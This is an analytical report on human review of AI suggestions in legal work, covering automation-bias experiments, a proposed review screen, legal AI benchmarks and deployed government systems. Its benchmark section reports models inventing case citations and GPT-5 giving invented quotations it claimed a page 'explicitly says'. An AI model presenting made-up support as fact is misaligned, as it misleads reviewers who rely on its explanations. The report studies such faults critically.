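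Ding and colleagues found that average trust, on a ten-point scale, was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. They conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their evidence for random citations is weak. In their regression, having a citation added 0.39 points and the citation being random subtracted 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13. They report only one direct comparison between random citations and none. It covers only answers whose citations people had checked, and it found no significant difference. The regression also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

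Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, but they did so for fewer than 10% of the answers that had a citation. They may have cared little about the answers because nothing depended on them.

Trust can also rise while acceptance falls. Kim and colleagues' participants followed fewer wrong answers when they had sources, but they were more confident in their final answers. After a wrong answer from the AI, average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 when the answer appeared by itself and 5.43 when only sources were added, although 68% of the people with sources had accepted the mistake.

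An "exists" label beside a suggested statute could have a similar effect to a random citation, even though the label would be true. It would appear on almost every suggestion, good or bad, and give the reviewer nothing to open. A safer design is for the software to look up each suggested statute before the reviewer sees it, remove or flag any it can't find, and show no label on the rest. None of these experiments tested such a label, so this advice rests on an analogy with citations.

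### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

If seeing a suggestion biases people towards it, a screen could hide it until they have decided for themselves. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts a quick decision to make people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some participants decided first and could then revise their choice, some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The simulated AI was wrong a quarter of the time. The table gives the results for identifying the right ingredient to remove.

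| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing functions more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.66, the difference in standard deviations). People still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three kinds of forcing function didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that making people decide first works better than making them wait.

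Overall accuracy hardly changed, which means forcing functions also made people reject more good advice. The averages imply that participants with forcing functions were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. At those rates, forcing functions would lower overall accuracy if fewer than about one in five suggestions were wrong. An office might accept that loss if a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary change.

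A 30-second wait for each of the seven requirements in a Los Angeles default judgment would use up three and a half of the four minutes that staff have for the whole file. Forcing functions reduced the system's popularity less than the paper's abstract suggests. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with forcing functions and 3.78 without, which was not a significant difference. They did find the system significantly more complex with forcing functions.

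*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) repeats the finding about unpopularity. It also appears to credit Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with showing that people rely less on AI when they must consider why a suggestion might be wrong. None of the three designs they reported asked people to do that, so the cited paper exists and is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim.

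Later evidence on forcing functions is mixed. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked participants to judge defendants accused of various crimes. Wrong advice from a supposed AI affected their judgments more when they saw it before deciding than when they saw it afterwards. This is the closest of these experiments to legal work, though the participants weren't deciding real cases. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues still moved towards the AI's estimates after making their own.

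Having people choose labels before they see the model's can also make their labelling more complete, if the software then shows them what they left out. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project that labelled more than 10,000 texts and revealed the model's labels only after people had chosen their own. The model found some labels the annotators had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence saying that a dish didn't look vegetarian. The project had no comparison group, so it shows that the method can find omissions but not how many it prevents.

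### Confidence scores, definitions and the accept button

Confidence scores have had little effect in the experiments that varied them. Levy and colleagues showed some clinicians a red warning on labels that were right 70% of the time and a star on those right 90% of the time. The flags made no noticeable difference to how many wrong labels people changed, and one clinician admitted paying them little attention. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference when they added a percentage to the AI's low-confidence suggestions. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so the benefit could have come from either. A more prominent warning might still work, particularly if it showed the reviewer what to check.

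There is less evidence on whether showing definitions helps. The clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study could click a button to read a concept's definition. Ten accepted "persistence", a mental trait, for a patient with a persistent cough, and six accepted "balloon dilatation", a procedure, for a heart condition called apical ballooning. None of these clinicians opened the definition. Beck and colleagues kept their rules on the screen throughout, and most participants still missed the error that depended on them. Neither study compared people who had a definition in view with people who didn't, so a well-placed definition may still help.

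The clinicians could accept a pre-filled label with one click, and some did so in under a second. Those who worked faster tended to make more errors. Levy and colleagues suspect that one-click acceptance was partly responsible, but they had no comparison group for whom accepting took more effort. None of these experiments tested a button that accepts a whole page of suggestions at once. Such a button could record labels the reviewer never looked at, so an office has good reason to avoid it even without a trial.

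The effort needed to reject a suggestion also matters. Beck and colleagues' participants accepted more wrong values when they had to type a correction. A rule that requires written reasons only for disagreement, as in some immigration enforcement, could have the same effect. Making acceptance and rejection take the same effort removes this incentive to accept.

Reviewers may also need a way to say that the file doesn't settle the matter. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers by about 16 percentage points in one experiment, and raising the stakes made no clear difference. The review screen should therefore offer a "cannot tell" button before it shows the suggestion.

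### A review screen for a suggested statute

Suppose the software reads the eviction file and suggests the Violence Against Women Act as a defence. That defence applies only if the tenancy has a qualifying federal subsidy, the tenant has suffered domestic violence, and the landlord is evicting the tenant because of that violence.

The screen first shows the intake notes and the landlord's notice, without any suggestions. The reviewer types the legal issues they can see, perhaps "eviction" and "police calls", or marks a point "cannot tell". Three candidate statutes then appear, none preselected, above a search box and a "none of these" option. The software has already checked each citation against the official code for the right state or for federal law, as in force on the date of the notice, and removed any that failed.

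When the reviewer opens a candidate, its conditions appear in the statute's words, one per row. Beside each condition is the relevant passage from the file, with a link to the page. The subsidy row shows the rent statement. The row about the reason for eviction shows both the phrase "repeated disturbances" and the note explaining why the police came, because the reviewer has to compare them. If the software found nothing for a condition, the row shows that and lets the reviewer search the whole file. The reviewer marks every row "met", "not met" or "cannot tell", and each answer takes the same number of clicks. The screen also lists any issue the software found that the reviewer hasn't mentioned.

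| Element | Check it makes cheaper | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic lookup of citation, place and date, with no "exists" badge | Existence, and part of relevance | Lookup removes the manual search. Leaving out the badge rests on weak evidence about trust |
| Candidates with none selected, and a search box | Relevance | Moderate for speed and for searching when a list looks poor. Untested against pre-filled labels alone |
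| Each condition beside passages for and against it | Relevance | Moderate. Mazes and quiz sources support it, and the Los Angeles tool used a similar layout, but nobody has tested the passages separately on legal labels |
| No written argument unless the reviewer asks for one | None directly. It removes a reason to skip the relevance check | Moderate. Arguments increased acceptance of wrong answers in two large studies, with one exception |
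| Reviewer's own issues first | Completeness. It also makes a wrong suggestion less persuasive | Mixed. It helped with meals and mock defendants, but other forcing functions failed in psychiatry |
| Equal effort to accept or reject, and no bulk acceptance | None directly. It removes a reason to accept a doubtful label | Weak for equal effort. Bulk acceptance is untested |
| Software's extra issues shown last | Completeness | Weak. Examples from one project without a comparison group |

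The screen has no confidence score, because the flags and percentages tested so far changed so little.

An office with four minutes per file wouldn't have time for all of this. It would do best to keep the automatic lookup and the rows of conditions and passages, and to ask reviewers to list the legal issues and name a statute before seeing the candidates in only a random tenth of cases. The office would then have a record of what reviewers choose unaided, and could count how often they switch from a right answer to the software's wrong one.

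## Tests of legal AI tools: invented items and real items that do not fit

The review screen described above relies on software to remove invented statutes before anyone sees them. Tests of legal AI tools give some idea of how often different systems invent items, how often they choose real items that don't fit, and how many of these faults other software can catch. Nearly all the tests measure software working alone, so they show which faults would reach a reviewer but not what the reviewer would do about them.

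### A legal aid classifier with 244 categories

FETCH, described in *That's So FETCH* (Steenhuis, 2025), sorts people's descriptions of their legal problems for the Oregon State Bar's online lawyer referral service and the Virginia Legal Aid Society's telephone intake. Three small language models each receive the description and the names of 244 categories, grouped under 15 broad headings such as "Real Property" and "Criminal Law". Each model returns the categories that seem to fit, and a keyword matcher and an older classifier called Spot also vote. FETCH gives more weight to the methods that have performed better, then shows the applicant the two categories with the most support. If the result is too uncertain, the applicant gets up to three follow-up questions. For example, someone who writes only "I am getting kicked out" gets questions about whether this is an eviction.

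Steenhuis tested FETCH on 419 real requests that staff in Oregon had labelled. One of its two suggestions matched the staff's label 97.37% of the time, compared with 96.66% for GPT-5 alone and about 87% for each of the three small models. The lead over GPT-5 is three requests, which could easily be chance, but FETCH costs about a third as much to run.

The test was easier than the number of categories suggests. Staff had labelled about 300 of the requests with only a broad heading, so those requests can't show whether FETCH chose the right category within it. In the eviction example, codes 61 and 63 are both housing codes, so they would score the same on a test of broad headings. For the other requests, Steenhuis gave half marks when only the heading matched. The published score equals 408 out of 419, which is the total after subtracting the 11 errors Steenhuis examined and no half marks,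 so either no answer earned half marks or half-right answers counted as passes.

The score also counts a pair of suggestions as correct even if the applicant then chooses the wrong one. Applicants are poorly placed to make this choice. Steenhuis points out that few would know that a dispute about Social Security disability benefits belongs under "Administrative Law".

Two of the 11 errors were duplicates. Of the other nine, Steenhuis attributes four to the staff and only two clearly to the software, which had defaulted to "General Litigation" when a more specific heading was right. The remaining three were ambiguous or involved two categories with much the same meaning. Steenhuis looked only at requests where FETCH and the staff disagreed, so the review would have missed any mistakes they shared. FETCH produced apparently relevant follow-up questions for four of the errors, but Steenhuis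 did not measure whether the answers would have improved the labels.

### Labels outside the list

Steenhuis doesn't report how often the models named a category that wasn't in the list, but an older study does. In *Topic Classification of Case Law Using a Large Language Model*, Sargeant, Izzidien and Steffek (2024) gave Claude 3 Opus a list of 108 areas of law and asked it to label 3,078 British cases involving summary judgment, a procedure for deciding a claim without a full trial. In a first run of 50 cases, two labels didn't match the list. The researchers then told the model to check that its topic was in the list and to reconsider if it wasn't. Even so, about 2% of the final labels were not in the list.

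Most of the invented labels were small changes of wording, such as "Procurement" for "Public procurement". Others were new topics, usually narrower than those on the list, such as "Restitution" for a case that belonged under "Contract". The model also made up abbreviations, using "CON" at different times for confidentiality, contempt of court and confidential information. The researchers found the invented labels by comparing the model's output with the list, which a simple program can do for every case.

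Real labels that didn't fit were much more common than invented ones. A legal expert checked a random sample of 342 cases and found 44 wrong labels. Four were invented topics, and the other 40 were in the list but wrong for the case. Those 40 are about 12% of the sample, compared with the 8% assumed in the cost-benefit example. In 25 of them, the model chose a dispute resolution topic, such as civil mediation, as the main subject and put the right topic second. The model also identified none of the six planning cases in the sample, so someone searching the labelled collection for planning law would have missed them all.

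The real error rate may be higher because the expert seems to have reviewed the model's labels instead of labelling the cases afresh. Lyberg's work on census coding shows that such reviews can miss many errors.

An enforced list would have prevented the 2% of labels outside the list, but neither study compared an enforced list with an unenforced one. If the model had been unable to write "Restitution", it might have chosen the correct label, "Contract", or civil mediation, which it often wrongly preferred. Claude 3 Opus is an old model, and newer ones probably use labels outside the list less often, so relevance checks would have to catch an even larger share of the errors.

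### Invented cases from successive ChatGPT models

Open-ended generation produces more invented items. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, ending with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting case citations. They counted a citation as invented if the case didn't exist or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page number to another.

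About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were invented. The rate fell to 1.23% for an early version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Documents in the experiment averaged about 11 citations. If each citation had the same independent chance of being invented, 13% of documents with 11 citations would contain at least one invention at the early GPT-4o's rate, and 53% would at GPT-5.1's rate. The newer models also tended to cite more cases per document, which increases both the risk of an invented citation and the work of checking.

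The figures don't show how often the newest models invent cases, especially when they can search a legal database. They also don't count real cases cited for arguments they don't support, so a model with a rate of 1.23% could have cited the wrong authority in a large share of its documents without this experiment detecting it.

### Retrieval and unsupported claims

Legal publishers tried to prevent hallucinations with retrieval, which gives their models real sources to write from. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested 2024 versions of three retrieval-based products with more than 200 queries. They found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, although a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced them "to nearly zero".

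The study's definition of hallucination covers false statements and false claims that a source supports a statement, so its percentages combine faults that need different checks. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, described a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that doesn't exist. Anyone who looked it up would have found the error. Lexis+ AI, from the rival publisher LexisNexis, relied on the abortion ruling *Casey*, a real decision that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. To catch that error, a reviewer had to check whether the decision was still good law.

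A tool with a low hallucination rate can still give unhelpful answers. Thomson Reuters' other product, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about half as often as Westlaw's tool, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete because it refused, missed the question or gave no source. These products have changed since 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The newer *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight retrieval systems that the researchers could examine more closely. Each system paired one of four language models with a search method that matched either words or meaning. The systems answered 149 questions in English on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French on a national civil code. Das and colleagues split each answer into factual claims and counted the answers with at least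 one claim that lacked support or contradicted the evidence.

GPT-5 with word search had such a claim in 20% of its GDPR answers and 8% of its civil code answers. The worst systems used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and reached 48% and 46%. When GPT-5 searched by meaning instead of by words, its rate on the GDPR rose from 20% to 36%.

Most faulty answers contained only one bad claim, which could be hard to find. GPT-5's GDPR answers with word search averaged about 18 claims each, and 15 of the 30 faulty ones had a single bad claim. If an 18-claim answer had one bad claim, a reviewer who spot-checked three claims would have a one-in-six chance of finding it.

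The exact rates are doubtful, however. For GPT-5 with word search, Das and colleagues report a contradicted claim in 16.6% of civil code answers but an unsupported or contradicted claim in only 8.3%. Under their definitions, the second figure should include the first, so it can't be smaller. They also tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert, and concluded that the patterns held. The Llama systems remained among the worst, but GPT-5's rate on the civil code with word search rose from 8% to 34%, level with one of the Llama systems.

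The new questions included some with a false premise, such as a duty that the law doesn't impose. Among the GDPR questions, all six systems did worst on these. Mistaken intake notes could have a similar effect, because software that relies on them can retrieve real rules and build a well-sourced argument for the wrong label.

### Software that looks for planted citation errors

Other software might find these errors before a reviewer has to. Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite to test this. It contains 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI was likely to have introduced such errors. The researchers planted errors in half the excerpts. They also added 300 short statements about what a particular case had decided, each written by a language model and checked by hand.

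The planted errors fall into five types. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can identify the first two, an invented citation and a name that belongs to a different case. Identifying the other three requires the text of the decision. The table gives the share of each type that three systems caught when they could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions.

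| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Right case, wrong page | 53% | 4% | 19% |
| Quotation slightly altered | 95% | 72% | 79% |
| Real case, wrong account of what it decided | 83% | 66% | 60% |

Suppose a set of briefs contains 100 errors, 20 of each type. At these rates, GPT-5 would leave about 14 for a human reviewer, all involving a real case under its right name. Claude would leave about 36, only one of them an invented case. After software has checked the citations, looking up names and numbers would therefore find few of the remaining errors, and the reviewer would need to spend most of the time reading decisions.

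The perfect scores for invented cases probably overstate the software's accuracy. The researchers invented these citations using names of law reports that don't exist, whereas a language model often produces a believable citation to a real series. The score for wrong accounts of a decision may also be too high. More than half the errors of this type came from the 300 model-written statements, of which 258 were false, so a system that marked every such statement as false would have done well on them.

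Wrong pages were hard to catch partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. About 20% of the decisions the systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. This is a problem of access to information, and a better model wouldn't necessarily solve it.

False alarms were also common. Only 41% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained an error, compared with 76% for Claude, which caught fewer errors. About a quarter of the citations in the full collection were faulty. In an ordinary brief with fewer errors, a larger share of the flagged passages would be false alarms.

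Many false alarms came from the existence check. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini flagged 66% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude about 11%. The better systems looked for other evidence, such as a later court document that cited the same case. An office that automatically deletes every citation missing from a free database would lose real authorities, particularly obscure ones. It would do better to mark missing citations "not found" and let the reviewer decide.

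GPT-5's warnings revealed more than ten real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs. One lawyer typed "216 F.3d 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659". Errors like this predate AI, and software can catch them easily.

### Invention, misapplication and omission

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark, tests for omissions, which LePhantomCite does not, and scores them separately from invention and misapplication. Its 1,414 items come from court work such as summarising decisions, finding precedents and identifying legal issues. In each item, a model reads a legal text and judges whether a prepared statement about it is right. Some of the wrong statements contain an invented fact or authority, some apply a real statute wrongly, and some leave out something legally essential. Three attorneys reviewed the answers.

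The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and here combine performance on the right and wrong statements. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if half the statements were right.

| Fault in the statement | GPT-5.4 | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Misapplied statute | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Omission | 0.53 | 0.45 |

Even GPT-5.4, the best model overall, did little better than guessing when something was missing. In one example, the Korean Supreme Court had held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the mental capacity to agree to it. The model Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that gave this conclusion but left out the evidence for it and the court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. Omissions were hardest to catch in lists of precedents, where the models' average score was 0.29.

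The format may have made omissions seem harder to detect than they are. A summary that leaves something out can consist entirely of true statements, so a model could reasonably not mark it as wrong. The researchers also limited each answer to 64 tokens (word fragments), which left the models little room to reason in writing. Still, the order of difficulty is the same as for the three checks in the eviction example. If software is poor at detecting omissions, an office can't use a second model's approval as evidence that the set of labels is complete.

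### The right case and the wrong page

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reports the most detailed test of whether software can check relevance. Verma took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and changed some of them in three ways. The change meant to be easiest to detect replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. A harder one, possible only for the court opinions, substituted another case that the same opinion had cited earlier. The hardest kept the right case but changed the page number to another real page, which usually contained nothing to support the claim.

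Each model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation gave no page, so it didn't have to search for anything. It then answered yes or no to whether the source supported the claim, and gave a reason. Missing page numbers therefore can't explain the errors, though they can in LePhantomCite.

Verma tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases and 74% to 93% of the cases from the same opinion. They caught a smaller share of the wrong pages, 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The figures for briefs are less certain because that collection had at most 145 citations with page numbers.

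Larger or newer models didn't always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest wrong pages in court opinions but also raised the fewest false alarms. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering raised its catch rate from 49% to 60% in opinions and from 64% to 82% in briefs, and slightly reduced its false alarms.

Verma attributes the missed errors to topical overlap. Two pages of one decision usually concern the same dispute and often the same area of law, and the models accepted that overlap as support for the claim. In one example, a brief passage quoted a rule that courts must analyse statements in context, but the wrong page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and produced a sentence about context that it claimed the page "explicitly says".

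For about two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted, its explanation included an invented quotation or paraphrase, presented as something the page expressly stated. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have little reason to doubt it.

Ordinary text search could have caught many of these errors. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page. The Los Angeles court tool already uses matching software for this purpose. An office could run the same kind of search first and use a language model only for claims without a quotation.

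Some of the missed errors may not have been errors, because a different page of the right case can support a claim by chance. A model that accepts such a page is marked wrong for a correct answer. Three legal analysts checked a small sample, and their judgments matched Verma's intended answers 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

### Stricter prompts and false alarms

Verma then gave the models stricter instructions to confirm that any quoted words appeared on the page, judge the page instead of the whole case, and avoid claiming that the page "expressly states" something it doesn't. The table shows how the share of wrong pages caught and the share of valid citations wrongly flagged changed for five of the configurations.

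| Model | Opinions: errors caught | Opinions: false alarms | Briefs: errors caught | Briefs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% → 52% | 4% → 5% | 54% → 77% | 5% → 7% |
| GPT-5.4, long reasoning | 60% → 73% | 13% → 20% | 82% → 89% | 14% → 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% → 68% | 11% → 14% | 83% → 89% | 12% → 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% → 78% | 12% → 36% | 75% → 91% | 12% → 37% |
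| GPT-4o | 61% → 78% | 35% → 49% | 80% → 89% | 51% → 59% |

With the stricter prompt, catch rates rose across all 14 configurations, by 10 to 28 percentage points in opinions and 7 to 36 points in briefs. False alarm rates rose by 1 to 25 points. Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made the models "more skeptical overall, not more selective". That is accurate for Gemini 2.5 Flash but too harsh for most of the others. In court opinions, the catch rate rose by more than the false alarm rate for 13 of the 14 configurations. Claude Opus 4.6's catch rate rose by 15 points, while its false alarm rate rose by one point.

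The best choice depends on how many citations are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations in a set of court opinions have the wrong page. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the ordinary prompt would catch about 28 of them and raise about 105 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 with the stricter prompt would catch about 26 and raise about 48 false alarms. A reviewer would have to read about 133 flagged pages with the first option and 74 with the second. At two minutes a page, the second option would save nearly two hours and miss about two more errors.

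Newer models have since replaced those in Verma's test, so the percentages may already be out of date. LePhantomCite tested Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than the Claude models Verma used, and it still missed a third of the real cases that a brief had misdescribed. The two tests aren't directly comparable, though, because Opus 4.8 had to find the decisions itself.

### From citations to case labels

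Like a citation for a claim, a label for a case can be real and on the right subject but still not fit. But checking a label usually means finding the relevant facts first, whereas Verma's models received the claim and the source text together. Software checking code 63 would first have to find the subsidy in the tenant's file. If it missed the subsidy, it could make the same mistake as the software that suggested the label.

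Labels may be easier to check in another respect. A legal aid office has a short list of codes and can define each one, while a court opinion may support a claim only by analogy. Code 63 is also a different item from the right code, not a different page of the same item, so the nearest match in Verma's test may be the wrong case from the same opinion. The models caught 74% to 93% of those errors. A wrong page number in the right case would often do less harm than a wrong code, since a careful reader may still find the support a few pages away.

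Benchmarks also can't show how people respond to the checker. A correct warning helps only if the reviewer acts on it, and a false one may lead them to replace a good label. If the checker gives no warning, a reviewer may decide there is no need to read the file. GPT-5's invented explanations could make this worse. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers when the AI explained them.

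To test a label checker, an office could take closed cases whose correct codes experts have settled independently, and replace some codes with others from the same part of the list. It would first measure the checker's catch rate and false alarms on its own. Half the reviewers would then work through the files with the checker's warnings, and half without. The most informative cases would be the wrong codes that the checker had missed. If reviewers with the checker accepted more of these than reviewers without it, the absence of a warning would be making them less careful.

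## Records of systems in use

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups. In early figures, clerks overrode it in just under 1 case in 100. Spanish police keep the risk level their software proposes in about 95% of reports of partner violence. Such records come from officials doing their ordinary work, with queues and supervisors that experiments rarely reproduce. But they mostly show only whether officials accepted a suggestion, and a high acceptance rate may mean that officials have stopped reading the suggestions or that the software is very good.

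The table compares four systems. Each uses a fixed set of labels or scores, so officials never had to check whether a label existed. Any mistakes they missed were about relevance.

| System | Suggestion | What the official can do | Acceptance | Did anyone know the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | One of three profiles defined by statute | Accept or change the profile | Just over 99% | No |
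| VioGén, Spanish police | Risk level | Keep or raise the level | About 95% | No |
| IPIC, UK Home Office | Next immigration action to consider | Accept, or reject with a reason | No figure disclosed | No |
| Child welfare hotline, Allegheny County | Risk score from 1 to 20 | Investigate the report or not | Lower when the score was wrong | The right score, but not the right decision |

The Spanish and American labels are risk classes, which predict what will happen to someone. The Polish and British ones are closer to legal categories, because they affect which rights a person has or which powers an official may use.

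### Job centres in Poland

In Poland, a clerk began by recording eight facts about an unemployed person, including age, gender, disability and time out of work. A computer-based interview brought the total to 24. The software turned these into a score and proposed a profile, which the clerk could accept or refuse.

The profile determined what help the person could apply for. People in profile I were likely to find work quickly, and those in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. Profile III was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

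According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks left the profile unchanged mainly because they lacked time to consider each case and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. That fear can deter even a clerk who has read the whole file from rejecting a suggestion. Practice varied between towns. In many job centres the computer's profile was final, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment.

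The override rate probably understates how often clerks disagreed with the software. During the interview, they had to match each person's answers to listed options, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who expected an unhelpful profile could choose a different option before the score appeared, and the log would show no override. AlgorithmWatch reports that decisions were sometimes adjusted to suit the unemployed person, and HIIG adds that the rules made a profile hard to change once the software had assigned it.

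Clerks could accept a profile without approving of the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The scoring rules also departed in places from the statute they were meant to apply, so a clerk could accept a correctly calculated profile that didn't match the law. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The Constitutional Court ruled against it in 2018 on the narrower ground that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system used.

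### Police risk levels in Spain

VioGén estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more violence. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, the software proposes a risk level, and the level determines how much protection the police provide. In its *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reported that officers kept the proposed level in 95% of cases.

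Officers could raise the level but not lower it. This is a sensible precaution, since a level that is too low could lead to a death. It also means that the 95% includes every case where an officer thought the level was too high.

Researchers can't tell from later events whether an officer chose the right risk level in a particular case. If a woman rated low risk is attacked, the rating may still have been reasonable given what the police knew, because low risk is not zero risk. If a woman rated high risk is not attacked, police protection may be the reason. Researchers can still compare whole groups, for instance by checking whether attacks are more common at each higher level. Legal labels are easier to audit individually, because an expert who reads the tenant's lease can usually tell whether code 63 was right when somebody accepted it.

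### Immigration enforcement in Britain

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool, or IPIC, suggests which immigration action a caseworker should consider next. It applies written rules that include or exclude people based on certain conditions, and does not learn from past cases. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK*, the tool's recommendations inform decisions on matters including detention, removal and denial of services. The campaign group spent a year requesting documents about the tool, then complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, in August 2025.

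Privacy International objects in particular to the review screen. Caseworkers have to give a justification when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, and they have more time to revise a rejection than an acceptance. As in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the extra work of justifying a rejection probably makes people accept more suggestions, both correct and incorrect, which would raise IPIC's acceptance rate.

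The Home Office describes the same process more favourably in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). It says it has no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate. After a recommendation is accepted, someone must still enter the action in the main casework system before it starts. These statements don't contradict Privacy International's, because an office can encourage rejections in its user guide and still discourage them by requiring staff to fill in an extra box each time.

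The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's description but did not test how caseworkers behave. The dispute was about whether the department could keep parts of its documents secret. The Home Office also says it checks all data and rules once a year by taking a random sample from a feature or rule. This check could show whether a rule picks out the right people but, as described, would not show whether caseworkers notice when it picks out the wrong ones.

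Neither side's account gives an acceptance rate. The Home Office could presumably calculate one from its accept and reject buttons, but the written reasons would cover every rejection and no acceptances, and any missed errors would be among the acceptances.

A related tool helps the Home Office review whether migrants on bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. It can calculate a "harm score", a risk class that sets the minimum time before someone can move to a device that isn't fixed to the body. It can also recommend keeping the tag or changing it. Privacy International says reviewers can only accept or reject this recommendation, and that the harm score itself appears to get no meaningful human review. A log of accepted and rejected recommendations would therefore leave out the harm score, even though it affects how long the person must wear the tag.

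### Child welfare calls with wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced better evidence than any of these acceptance rates. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a score from 1 to 20. For a time, the software miscalculated some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

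Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had information that could help them notice when a score looked odd. The finding counts against the view that officials under pressure simply follow the score.

It shows only that staff treated wrong scores differently from right ones, not that they caught most of the errors. The researchers also knew only what the score should have been, not whether each child was in danger. A miscalculated score may contradict everything else in the file, whereas code 63 agrees with the first line of the tenant's notes, so staff who notice a wrong score could still miss an error like code 63.

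### Court classifiers and document review

Brazil would be a good place to collect figures on real legal labels because its courts give cases subject codes from a national table. VICTOR, a classifier built for the Supreme Federal Court, matches appeals to numbered legal questions that the court has agreed to settle for all similar cases. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) credits digital records and strong central leadership for the spread of AI in Brazilian courts, which face the world's highest rate of litigation. National rules bar courts from using AI to predict reoffending from personality traits and require safeguards for high-risk uses.

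Published tests of VICTOR measure how well it reproduces labels that people had already assigned, not what staff do with a new suggestion. Courts that describe results from daily use tend to report processing time. Ferrari and colleagues, for example, cite an IBM case study for the claim that some systems cut processing time by more than half. A court could achieve that reduction by making labels easier to check or by no longer checking them.

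France's Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, has worked on software that proposes which chamber should take an appeal. It doesn't seem to have published an override rate either, but it can find mistakes when they occur because a chamber that receives the wrong appeal has good reason to send it back. Some errors in legal aid would surface the same way, such as when a lawyer for private tenants opens a file and finds a housing subsidy. But if a case lacked the code for domestic abuse, no specialist would receive it and notice the omission.

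In document review, law firms track the "overturn rate", the share of the software's coding decisions that reviewers change. It equals 100% minus the acceptance rate, so a low overturn rate is as hard to interpret as a high acceptance rate.

### Two offices with the same acceptance rate

The acceptance rate depends on three quantities:

Acceptance = p(1 − o) + (1 − p)u
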